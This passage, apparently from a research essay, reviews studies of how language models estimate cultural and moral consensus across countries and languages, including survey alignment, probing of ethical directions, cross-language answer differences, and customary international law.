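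A model can also be right about "most" while being wrong about many countries. In the case with compression but no offset, 69% of societies accept the behaviour and the model's estimates imply that 84% do. If the estimates also correlate with the truth at 0.27, GPT-5's average, and both follow normal distributions, the model would wrongly count about 23 of 100 societies as accepting the behaviour and about 9 as rejecting it. It would be right that most societies accept the behaviour, but it would misclassify about 32 of the 100, compared with 31 if it had assumed that all of them accept it.

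Unrelated errors about individual countries largely cancel in an average. If 100 estimates are each off by about half a point in random directions, their average is off by only about 0.05. In a count, random errors pull the result towards an even split but, with enough societies, don't reverse it. Random errors as large as the true differences between societies would reduce the 69% in the example to 64%. An offset shared by every country doesn't shrink, however many countries the model includes.

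Asking several models helps only if their errors differ. All four models in the study of everyday norms had negative offsets, so averaging their estimates would give an offset of about −0.40, worse than using GPT-5 or Claude alone. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that leading models' reasons for moral judgements were closer to one another than to those of human annotators. For principles about duty, the overlap between people's choices and the models' was only 0.235, where 1 would mean identical choices. Three chatbots that give the same account of world opinion may therefore be making the same mistake.

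### Tests of worldwide claims

No published study seems to have asked models whether most societies accept various practices and checked the answers against a count. Researchers could do this with the survey of everyday norms. They could ask a model in how many of the 90 societies the average rating is above zero, then compare its answer with the survey's count and with a count based on the model's own estimates for the 90 societies. If the model's answer differed from the count based on its own estimates, it would be getting the worldwide figure from somewhere else, perhaps a general statement in its training text.

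The nearest evidence comes from the climate study by Powdthavee and Geiger. People in the average country believed that 41% of their compatriots would pay to fight global warming, but about 70% said they would. The January version of the study reports each model's average gap between these figures when the request included the share who would pay. Subtracting that gap from 70% gives the model's average estimate of what people believed.

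| Source | Average gap (percentage points) | Share of compatriots that people supposedly think would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 28.7 | 41% |
| Claude | 27.3 | 43% |
| Llama | 24.0 | 46% |
| GPT | 15.4 | 55% |
| Gemini | 14.2 | 56% |

All four models overestimated the share of their compatriots that people thought would pay. GPT and Gemini overestimated it by so much that people in the average country seemed to expect most of their compatriots to pay, when in fact they expected most not to.

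## Whether a model's own values affect its reports about others

People tend to assume that others share their opinions. A language model could make a similar error if training has led it to favour some moral views and those views bias its estimates of what other people believe. A model's "values" here are the pattern in its answers about what is right or desirable. That pattern could distort its reports whether or not the model believes anything.

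### Whose opinions the default answers resemble

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers put the questions to a model made by Anthropic, their employer, without naming a country. They then compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of people in each country who had chosen it. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

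Even the countries closest to the model overall could differ widely from it on a particular question. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the survey, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, repeated the comparison with eight newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 144 World Values Survey questions in 66 countries. They scored each model's match with each country from 0 to 1. GPT-5 had the best average, 0.86, so its percentages would have to move by about 14% of the answer scale's length to match a typical country's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile, but 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. Its answers were not especially close to Chinese opinion,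 although its developer is Chinese.

A country can score well because its opinions are near the middle of the world's. To allow for this, Liu, Kaneko and Chu also measured how close each country was to the average of human opinion. Despite its high score, Chile was closer to that average than to DeepSeek-R1. The United States was about equally close to both. Some rich countries were closer to the model, while most countries, especially developing ones, were closer to the human average.

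These models had to give a percentage for every option, which looks more like a forecast of how unspecified people would answer than a personal opinion. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) came even closer to asking about people in general in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They told twelve models to answer ten survey questions as a human being, usually "an average" or "a typical" one, and placed the answers on a well-known map of national values. One axis runs from survival values, such as a concern for security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation.

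The map's formula gives the 88 surveyed countries an average of 0.38 on this axis. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten were all further towards self-expression than the average country, ranging from 0.88 for a small Gemma model to 6.05 for GPT-4o mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1.28 and GPT-4o at 3.66. The average gives each country equal weight regardless of population, but a model that could answer as a typical human being should not score so far to one side of most of the world's countries.

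### Does holding an opinion change the estimate?

Uneven training text could cause both a model's Western-leaning default answers and its errors about other people, so the lean doesn't show that the model's values cause the errors. One way to test whether they do is to change the model's opinion, keep everything else the same, and see whether its estimate of what other people believe changes.

*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) used a classic experiment to test language models for the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's choices. In one story, a professor lets students vote on whether to write a term paper alone or in groups of three. The researchers told each model that it was a student who had chosen one option, then asked what percentage of people would agree. Claude 3 estimated that 60% would prefer to work alone when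 told it had chosen to work alone, and 40% when told it had chosen a group. GPT-4's estimate hardly changed in this story, but all four models showed the effect in three of the four stories.

Some shift in the estimate is reasonable, because one student's choice is weak evidence about what other students would choose. Someone who knew nothing about students, and thought every possible split equally likely, would estimate (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67%, for an option after learning that one person had picked it. A model that has learned from a large amount of text about students should shift its estimate much less. The experiment therefore shows that a stated opinion can shift an estimate by more than it should. It doesn't show that opinions acquired in training have the same effect, because the opinions it tested were stated in the prompt.

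Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, found a more reassuring result. They described an invented hobby, "glubbing", to GPT-4, gave it the weekly hours 100 people spent on it, and told it either that glubbing was good for health or that it was bad. When they asked for the first number that came to mind, GPT-4's answers shifted from the average towards the healthier end. When they asked for the average, its answers did not differ detectably from the true figure.

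Another of their experiments, which used real quantities such as hours of television, is much weaker evidence. GPT-4's spontaneous answers were mostly small numbers whatever the question, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. Since the ideal amount of lying, cheating or drunk driving is zero, a small number will usually fall on the ideal side of the average by accident.

GPT-4 could report the average hours of glubbing accurately because its prompt contained all 100 figures. A question about what most societies think of divorce comes with no figures, so the model has to rely on what it learned from its training data, which mixes facts about people's opinions with judgements about divorce.

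### Ethical judgements inside the model

In *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models* (2025), Ramezani and Xu looked for this mixture in the internal calculations of six models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, examining each model before and after instruction tuning.

A model processes text in successive layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Ramezani and Xu gave the models 6,658 short scenarios that English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain had labelled right or wrong. They took the list h for the last token of each scenario and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from it:

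probability that the scenario is right = σ(θ · h + β)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β is a constant, and θ is a list of weights with the same length as h. The weights define a direction, and the classifier labels scenarios towards one end as right and those towards the other as wrong. The classifier did best on a tuned Llama 3.1 model, where it was correct on 82% of new scenarios, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common label.

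The researchers then used 1,818 short stories about etiquette from 75 countries. In one, Emily visits her friend Nadia and presents a bouquet with both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon. They asked each model whether the behaviour was socially acceptable and measured how closely its internal representation of the story pointed in the "right" direction. The more closely a story matched that direction, the less the tuned Llama 2 13B model leaned towards "no" for acceptable customs (a correlation of −0.55) and the more it leaned towards "yes" for unacceptable ones (0.59). Across the models, acceptable customs from North America, Europe and Central Asia matched the direction best, and those from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa matched it least.

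These figures don't yet show that values interfere with reports about other societies, because the stories leave out the country. A model that doesn't know it is judging Lebanese manners has to use some general idea of good behaviour, so the 75-country test mostly measures default answers. The direction may also represent general approval rather than ethics. If so, a close match could just mean that the model was about to answer "yes".

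A second test, with 1,227 multiple-choice questions, avoids the first problem by naming the culture in each question. One question is whether Polish people smile a lot when they meet. The correct answer is that they nod politely and avoid prolonged eye contact, but a model may choose the answer that they smile warmly. Ramezani and Xu checked whether the wrong answers that models chose matched the "right" direction better than the correct answers they missed. The wrong answers matched better in five of the six tuned models and three of the six untuned ones. In those five tuned models, the differences were small to moderate, between 0.13 and 0.51 standard deviations.

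This result is the best direct evidence that a model's idea of good behaviour affects what it reports about a named society. But the result could also arise because descriptions of people meeting may mention warm smiles more often than polite nods. Ramezani and Xu accept that a shortage of training text could explain some of the errors.

To test whether the direction θ affects a model's answers, the researchers added a multiple of it to the model's internal representation while the model judged the etiquette stories. The tuned Llama 2 13B model then wrongly rejected fewer customs but wrongly approved more. Its F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, improved, and the score of the untuned Llama 2 7B rose by 20%. This shows that the direction influences the answers, which the correlations alone could not establish. But the models may not have become any better at telling acceptable customs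 from unacceptable ones, because F1 in its usual form does not count correct rejections. Of the 1,818 stories, 943 describe acceptable behaviour and 875 do not, so a program that approved of everything would score 2 × 943 / (2 × 943 + 875), or 0.68. A more informative test would be to remove the direction from a model and see whether it makes fewer errors about named countries.

### What instruction tuning does

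Instruction tuning strengthened the connection between the ethical direction and the models' errors in most pairs. The table gives the correlation between how well an acceptable custom matched the direction and how strongly the model leaned towards rejecting it.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.40 | −0.64 |
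| Mistral 7B | −0.50 | −0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | −0.27 |

The Gemma models are the main exception. The smaller one shows almost no connection after tuning, and the larger one shows a weaker connection than the Llama and Mistral models do.

Tuning could have this effect even if the people who rate the sample replies are perfectly representative. Suppose that 60% of people would give answer A and 40% answer B, and a model reproduces those shares. If raters prefer replies that give answer B and training triples the weight of those replies, the ratio of A to B becomes 0.6 to 1.2, so the model now gives answer B two times in three. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) argues more generally that training on preferences will pull a model away from human behaviour if the model initially matched it.

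Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found such a pull in predictions of what people do. They compared 120 pairs of models, before and after this kind of training, on more than 10,000 human decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation. The untuned models predicted better by nearly ten to one when games lasted several rounds and players could retaliate or return favours. The tuned models did better on one-off textbook games and in the first round of the longer ones, where people are more likely to behave as theory recommends. A tuned model might similarly be better at reporting the rule a society professes than how people treat one another after a quarrel.

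The evidence from opinion surveys is less clear. Durmus and colleagues varied how much they trained their model on human feedback and were surprised to find no strong effect on which countries' answers the model's answers resembled. Most of its earlier training text was in English, so its answers may have resembled those from much the same countries before the feedback training began.

### Generic rules and hidden stereotypes

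Models sometimes exaggerate how far a society's views differ from their own default answers, which is the opposite of the error they would make if they simply projected their own values onto everyone. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. With no country named, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave 73.9%. In the survey, about 31% of Russians chose that answer, the same share as Americans.

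*Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 the plots of 80 films, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States, and asked for the social rules behind each story. People from those countries wrote rules for the same films, and others rated both sets. The raters found GPT-4's rules about as accurate as the human ones, apart from a small gap for China. But GPT-4's rules were more generic, and raters called them stereotypical less often than the rules people had written about their own cultures.

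The researchers then reversed the task by giving GPT-4 rules that raters had considered stereotypical, plus a few whose opposites were stereotypes, and asking it to judge them as someone from each country. Answering as a Chinese person, it most often disagreed that "It is bad to work all of the time", while Chinese raters moderately agreed. Answering as an Iranian, it nearly always strongly agreed that young bachelors should not live alone, but Iranian raters were divided. Instruction tuning had apparently trained GPT-4 not to produce such generalisations unprompted but had not removed them.

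Five people judged each rule, and those recruited online lived in English-speaking countries, so their views may differ from opinion in China or Iran. The method may also have exaggerated GPT-4's certainty, because the researchers built its distribution of opinion from 30 separate answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that even when such models can describe a spread of opinion, they often can't reproduce it through repeated answers. GPT-4 might have done better if the researchers had asked it what percentage of Iranians would agree.

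A stereotype can also be accurate. GPT-4 predicted that Indians would strongly approve of marrying within one's own religion, and the Indian raters did approve, though they considered the rule highly stereotypical. Training a model to avoid all such statements would make some of its reports less accurate.

### Are the values stable enough to measure?

Asking whether a model's values affect its reports assumes that the model has a fairly consistent set of values, which some researchers doubt. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five leading models and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the survey, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

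Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. The original test had forced the model to choose between two groups. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when they offered four options without a neutral one, but when they added "No preference", it chose that in every comparison.

If a model's answers to a question vary with chance and rewording, that is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say that the model has, for instance, German values. Nguyen and Ahmad studied twelve models and found that this variation was larger than the spread of average answers across models in 42% of cases. Making the prompt friendlier or more combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries.

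But their ratio doesn't measure whether the models lean the same way. If all twelve gave nearly the same strongly Western answer, the spread between them would be small and the ratio large, even though the lean would be obvious. The lean was still present, since all ten models that could be placed on the map were on its self-expression side. Country rankings were also stable in Liu, Kaneko and Chu's study. When they shuffled the options or changed the examples in the prompt, each model's new country scores correlated with its old ones at 0.96 or higher.

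Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Each model's answers varied around a fairly stable centre. Most models were further from their nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other. A default answer called "American" may therefore be far from Americans' answers, and only closer to them than to those of other countries.

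Khan and colleagues say their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. But even stable survey answers may not predict much else. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) found that larger models gave more stable answers, but that the values they expressed correlated only weakly with the actions they preferred. To learn whether values distort a report, researchers should therefore examine the report itself rather than infer distortion from a questionnaire.

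### Reporting a view without endorsing it

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) argue that making a model's answers less Western can conflict with human rights. They had five models answer the World Values Survey, and three models judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. GPT-3.5's answers were the most WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), and those of BLOOM, a model trained on 46 languages, were the least.

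| Share of answers judged to violate | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 15.6% | 14.0% |
| Southeast Asian declaration | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| Arab charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| African charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models were more likely to violate human rights. GPT-4's low violation rates support this, but the other results are mixed. BLOOM did worse than GPT-3.5 under the Universal Declaration but slightly better under all three regional charters. The judging was also imprecise. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 91% of a sample of answers, but if about 14% of those answers were violations, a judge that never found a violation would have matched on 86%.

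Giving a model good values can conflict with making it reflect what people believe when the model speaks for itself, but the conflict largely disappears when it describes what others believe. BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children "is not a real man", and a developer has good reason to prevent that even if many people somewhere would say the same. But a model can condemn wife-beating and still report that only 23% of people surveyed in Tajikistan said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 91% in New Zealand.

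On one question, the study's scoring confused a model's report about the world with its values. The question asked how often opposition candidates in the country's elections are prevented from running. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "Fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of the right to take part in government. But the answer is a factual claim about elections, and it is correct for some countries. A developer who trained a model to avoid such "violations" would teach it to misreport repression in those countries.

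To follow the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, a model has to identify which views are widely shared. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to keep a strong default of respecting basic norms that most people share, such as opposition to murder, torture and exploitation. On contested questions, it asks Claude to give balanced information and generally not to volunteer its own opinion. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to describe significant views fairly and to give each attention that reflects its support. A model that mistook its own default view on sex between unmarried adults for the general view would treat the question as settled, although nearly a third of Americans and Russians disagree with that view.

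## The same question asked in different languages

A question about the whole world, such as whether most countries prohibit something, has the same correct answer in English and in Hindi, so a model's answer should not change with the language. Language can be a useful clue for local questions, since someone who asks in Italian how much notice a landlord must give probably wants Italian law. Researchers have mostly asked models questions that name no place and compared their default answers across languages. These experiments did not ask directly about most countries or societies, so they provide only indirect evidence about models' claims of consensus.

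### A wedding dinner in four languages

*Experimental Comparative Law 2.0?* (Engel 2024) gave GPT-3.5 a dispute between a caterer and a customer. The model was already outdated, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. In February, the caterer agrees to supply 200 guinea fowl dinners for a wedding in May, at €90 each. In April, bird flu breaks out and the authorities stop deliveries of domestic poultry. Imported birds cost more, and the caterer will deliver only for €120 per dinner. The customer replies that the caterer bears the risk of higher purchase prices.

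Engel asked the model for its best guess about whether a court would adjust the contract. He named no country, changed only the language, and collected 100 answers in each. More than two thirds of the German answers predicted an adjustment, compared with about half in English, a little over a third in French, and almost none in Italian. With 100 answers, chance typically moves such a rate by about five points, too little to explain the gap between German and Italian. The gap between English and French was not statistically significant.

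One possible explanation is that the model had learned real differences between legal systems. German courts have long been fairly willing to adjust contracts when circumstances change, and the German civil code now expressly allows it. French law traditionally held people to what they had signed, but since a 2016 reform it has let a party ask to renegotiate if an unforeseeable change makes the contract excessively burdensome. Engel suggests that the model may have learned the older French rule from older texts.

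The Italian answers are harder to interpret. Italian law lets a party in the caterer's position ask a court to end the contract, and the customer can prevent this by offering fairer terms. The answer "No adjustment" may therefore be correct as doctrine. But a customer who could lose the caterer three weeks before the wedding is under much the same pressure to pay more, so the Italian and German rules may have nearly the same effect in practice.

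The English result fits the legal explanation worst. English courts do not rewrite a contract because costs have risen. At most, they treat the contract as ended, and a higher price is rarely enough for that. If the model had been reporting national law, the English rate should have been near the bottom, but it was the second highest. Engel did not ask lawyers from the four countries to decide the case, so there is no correct figure to compare the rates with.

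His other explanation is that the model had absorbed social attitudes. In the World Values Survey, Germany, Britain, France and Italy rank in nearly the same order on trust, trustworthiness and left-wing views as their languages do in the experiment. A model that associates German with trust and fairness might predict more accommodating courts. But the match is weak evidence, because many other measures put the four countries in that order. The latitudes of their capitals, for example, match it exactly. Britain is also a doubtful stand-in for English, since much of the English text that models are trained on is American.

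The Italian result may have a simpler problem. Engel also tested three other wordings, including one that asked whether an adjustment would be just. His appendix prints the same Italian instructions for that question as for the prediction about courts. If he used them as printed, the rate near zero is not a prediction about courts. However, his summary of the key phrases lists different Italian words for the two questions, so the appendix may simply contain a copying error.

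Engel wanted to use the variation in a model's answers to a repeated question to represent disagreement among people. He chose GPT-3.5 because the answers of two GPT-4 models varied much less. He did not report whether the GPT-4 models' answers changed with the language of the question.

### Laws without a country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested newer models on a much wider range of law. They gave 60 short prompts, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", in English and Chinese to four models from American developers and three from Chinese ones. They submitted each prompt once without further instructions, once with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and once with a demand for a single best answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded which country's rules each one used. A second annotator checked 150 of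 them and chose the same label 83% of the time.

The table combines their figures for American and Chinese models and leaves out the "helpful" condition, which gave broadly similar results to no instruction.

| Instruction | Language | United States | China | Another single place | Several countries | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
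| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| One answer only | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

When the models had to give one answer, they assumed American rules in three quarters of their English answers and China's rules in just over half of their Chinese answers. Without that requirement, they used American rules alone in fewer than a quarter of their English answers and compared several countries in nearly half. The share of Chinese answers based on China's rules hardly changed.

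The language of the question mattered more than the developer's nationality. When the Chinese models had to give one answer in English, 81% of their answers used American rules. GPT-5.4, an American model, did not use American rules in any of its 180 answers to Chinese prompts.

The "generic" category, which covers answers that describe general principles without identifying a country, matters most for consensus claims. Wang and Suresh give the example "most countries use a progressive income-tax schedule". They coded only which country an answer relied on, not whether it was accurate, and they did not compare the content of generic answers in the two languages. A model could answer in English that most countries do one thing and in Chinese that most do another, and both answers would get the same label. The label would also cover an answer that described one country's practice without naming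 the country, as ChatGPT's reply to Justice Chitkara may have done.

Wang and Suresh warn that their design does not isolate language as the cause. A translated prompt differs in wording as well as language, and companies may add hidden instructions that adapt a chatbot to its users' region. Hidden instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers ran three of the models on their own equipment and found the same pattern. Wording is a more serious possibility. The Chinese prompts used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One asked about *xingzheng fuyi* (administrative reconsideration), a procedure with its own statute in China. The researchers had tried to remove local terms, but this prompt still pointed to a particular country.

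Guessing a user's country from their language is often sensible. Most people who write in simplified Chinese live in China, and many of them will want Chinese rules. The guess is worse for English, which people use in dozens of legal systems, and it can badly mislead a Chinese-speaking immigrant in Germany who needs to claim unemployment insurance. When a user asks what most countries require, the model doesn't need to guess, because the question already specifies which countries it covers. The study does not settle whether models then stop favouring the country they associate with the language.

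### Moral judgements across languages

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, put 13 questions from two international surveys to GPT-4o mini. Each question asks how justifiable something is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), on topics including cheating on taxes, divorce, abortion, the death penalty and political violence. The researchers asked each question ten times in each language, without naming a country. They then calculated each country's score by weighting the model's answers in each language by the share of survey respondents there who had used it. Switzerland's score, for example, is about 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian.

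The model's answers varied across languages and matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. On cheating, bribery and similar offences, its answers were almost total condemnation in every language and were harsher than those of the people surveyed. On political violence, which nearly everyone surveyed rejects, the model's answers differed more between languages than people's answers did between countries. Vicario and colleagues suspect that these answers depended on how severe an act the model took "political violence" to mean.

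On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers stayed close to the range typical of WEIRD countries. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model is more or less accepting than people elsewhere. The researchers describe it in their results as more restrictive than people outside the WEIRD countries. But they define the difference as the survey figure minus the model's, so the negative values they report would mean the model is more accepting. That would also fit their observation, in the discussion, that people in WEIRD countries accept these things more than people elsewhere do. The written results therefore don't support a firm claim about the direction of the difference.

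The design also gives Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia the same model score, whatever their people think, because all seven used Arabic questionnaires. The survey questions ask what "you" think, so the answers are the model's default judgements and not estimates of what anyone else believes. The shared score therefore isn't evidence that the model believes Tunisians and Iraqis agree.

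*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared such judgements with those of native speakers. Its current version covers 13 open models and six languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Some of its tests are translations of English or Chinese dilemmas, so a low score in Hindi could reflect a bad translation or a norm that Indians don't share. To avoid this, the study also used 194 dilemmas per language that people had written and judged in that language. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' scores ranged from 0.75 in English to 0.32 in Hindi.

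On a question with two possible answers, random guessing would usually score about 0.5. The score of 0.32 in Hindi may mean that models misread the instructions or kept giving the same reply. The dilemmas also differ between languages, and the Hindi ones may have been harder. The gap, though large, therefore does not show that models have learned a peculiar version of Hindi speakers' morality. On the translated Chinese dilemmas, the models scored highest in Russian, not English.

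Farid and colleagues then checked whether the models' choices followed the values of the people who had judged the dilemmas. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, they found no significant link between the models' choices and any of the values they measured. In English and Spanish, fairness predicted the choices, but in opposite directions. Care, which psychologists often describe as a nearly universal concern, did not predict the choices in any of the six languages.

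### Why different answers may not be local ones

A model may, in a limited sense, draw on Chinese opinion when it answers in Chinese. Farid and colleagues traced phrases in OLMo 2's answers to matching documents in its public training data. About 89% of the matches for its Chinese answers were in Chinese, and most came from Chinese sources. Although a matching phrase doesn't prove that a document caused an answer, the researchers conclude that drawing on local text doesn't necessarily produce local moral judgements.

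Language is also a poor proxy for society. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that Arabic, English, Portuguese and Spanish are each spoken in countries with quite different values. The models that Eriksson and colleagues tested failed to reproduce the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether asked in Arabic or in English.

A better approach is to name the society. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, asked ten models 63 survey questions in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular culture's perspective. Naming the culture brought the answers closer to the survey results than changing the language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. Even then, the answers stayed too close to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.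 *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* cautions that mentioning a country often changes a model's answers considerably but doesn't always bring them closer to people's answers.

Different models can also respond to the same change of language in opposite ways. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared prompts in English with prompts in a country's own language, naming the country in both. In the local language, Claude's answers put more weight on the group and Gemini's put more on the individual. Both changes could bring the models closer to local opinion only if the models had started on opposite sides of it. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) found that switching between Chinese and English did not reliably produce the differences psychologists would expect, and on one task produced the reverse.

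### Why the same answer may not be true

If a yes-or-no question about the world means the same thing in two languages, and a model answers yes in one and no in the other, exactly one of the answers is wrong. A researcher can therefore detect errors without knowing the right answers. Suppose a model gives different answers in English and Spanish to 30 of 100 such questions. Then at least 30 of its 200 answers are wrong, an average error rate of at least 15% across the two languages.

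Agreement between languages is less informative than disagreement, because its value depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time in each language. If its errors in the two languages were unrelated, it would give the right answer twice on 64 of 100 questions and the wrong answer twice on 4, so a matching answer would be right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). But if the model uses the same stored belief in both languages, its answers will match on all 100 questions and still be wrong on 20, and the user will learn nothing by asking in a second language.

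Real models probably fall between these extremes, and some evidence suggests that they share a good deal across languages. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) had models draw morals from stories in many languages. The models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did, and concentrated on a narrower set of widely shared values. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found no significant difference between English and Chinese answers for most of the models and values it tested. This may mean, as the paper suggests, that models give everyone the same cultural profile, but a test can also miss a real difference when there is too little data.

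Stable answers are not always more accurate in law, either. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) tested older Gemini and Llama models on several legal tasks. Answers in English generally changed less when the researchers repeated a question, but answers in other languages sometimes scored higher.

### A test that users can run

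Anyone who reads two languages, or has a friend who does, can ask a chatbot the same worldwide question in both. This works better with languages from places likely to differ on the subject, and with a question whose answers can be compared, such as a number and a list. "In how many UN member states could a healthy woman lawfully have an elective abortion at 17 weeks, counted from her last period, on 1 January 2026?" is better than "Is abortion widely accepted?" The question should not mention the user's own country, and each attempt should start in a new conversation so that the model can't copy its earlier answer.

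Suppose the chatbot answers 40 in English and 70 in Arabic. At least one number is wrong, and the user can start by checking the countries that appear in only one list. But the difference may not come from the language, because a model can give different answers to the same question in the same language. Asking three times in each language gives a rough idea of how much the answers vary by chance. If the English answers alone range from 35 to 75, the model isn't a reliable source for the number.

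Translation can also create false differences. Engel could not find exact French or Italian equivalents of the English word "fair", and "elective" may be just as difficult in some languages. If a user relies on the chatbot to translate its own answers, the translation can also hide a real disagreement. Chatbots that search the web may find different pages in each language, and some adapt their answers to a user's location or past conversations. In those cases, the test compares whole products in use, not just what a model has learned.

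The test can therefore give a user reason to distrust an answer, but it can't show that the answer is right. If the chatbot gives 40 in both languages, it may have counted correctly, or it may have learned one outdated total that websites have translated many times.

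## Tests on customary international law

Agreement among states can create a rule of customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Someone who claims that states agree may therefore be claiming that a country has a legal duty, even if its government never signed a treaty on the subject. More is at stake in such a claim than when a chatbot wrongly tells a user that most countries ban a practice, an error that doesn't change those countries' laws.

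### Practice accepted as law

In the 1960s Denmark, the Netherlands and West Germany could not agree on how to divide the bed of the North Sea. A 1958 treaty provided for equidistance, a boundary on which every point is equally far from the nearest coasts of the two countries, but West Germany had not joined it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, had to decide whether equidistance bound West Germany anyway as customary law. In 1969 it ruled that a customary rule required a settled practice and evidence that states followed it because they believed the law obliged them to. *Customary International Law in the Reasoning of International Courts and Tribunals* (2022) recounts that the Court found West Germany was not bound by the equidistance rule.

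The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, restated this method in 2018 in sixteen conclusions, which appear in the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019). State practice can include statutes, court decisions, diplomatic letters, military operations, official statements and sometimes a failure to act. It must be "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent". Practice is therefore counted by state, but the conclusions set no percentage and don't weight states by population. The conduct of campaign groups and companies doesn't create custom, though it may help a lawyer assess what states do.

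The second element is opinio juris, a state's acceptance that a practice is legally required or permitted. Governments commonly lay out red carpets for visiting presidents and refrain from arresting foreign ambassadors, but they consider only the second a legal obligation. Lawyers look for opinio juris in sources such as public statements, government legal opinions, court decisions and treaties. A state's silence may also be evidence if the state could have reacted and the circumstances called for a reaction. The conclusions require separate evidence for each element. If a country abolishes the death penalty because its voters dislike it, the change adds to the practice of abolition but doesn't show that the country thinks international law requires abolition.

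A state can exempt itself from a customary rule as a persistent objector. It must object clearly while the rule is forming, make its objection known to other states and maintain it. Quietly breaking the rule is not enough. For example, suppose states are gradually coming to accept a territorial sea, the coastal water a state controls, of 12 nautical miles, and one state insists that the limit is three. If that state meets these conditions, the finished rule doesn't bind it. The conclusions do not address how this applies to peremptory norms (jus cogens), such as the ban on torture. Lawyers generally think no state can exempt itself from these norms.

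### What the chatbots got right

In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis (2025) questioned ChatGPT and Meta AI about several possible customary rules. Both are American professors of international law, and they judged the answers using their own expertise. They published the conversations, so other lawyers can check their judgement.

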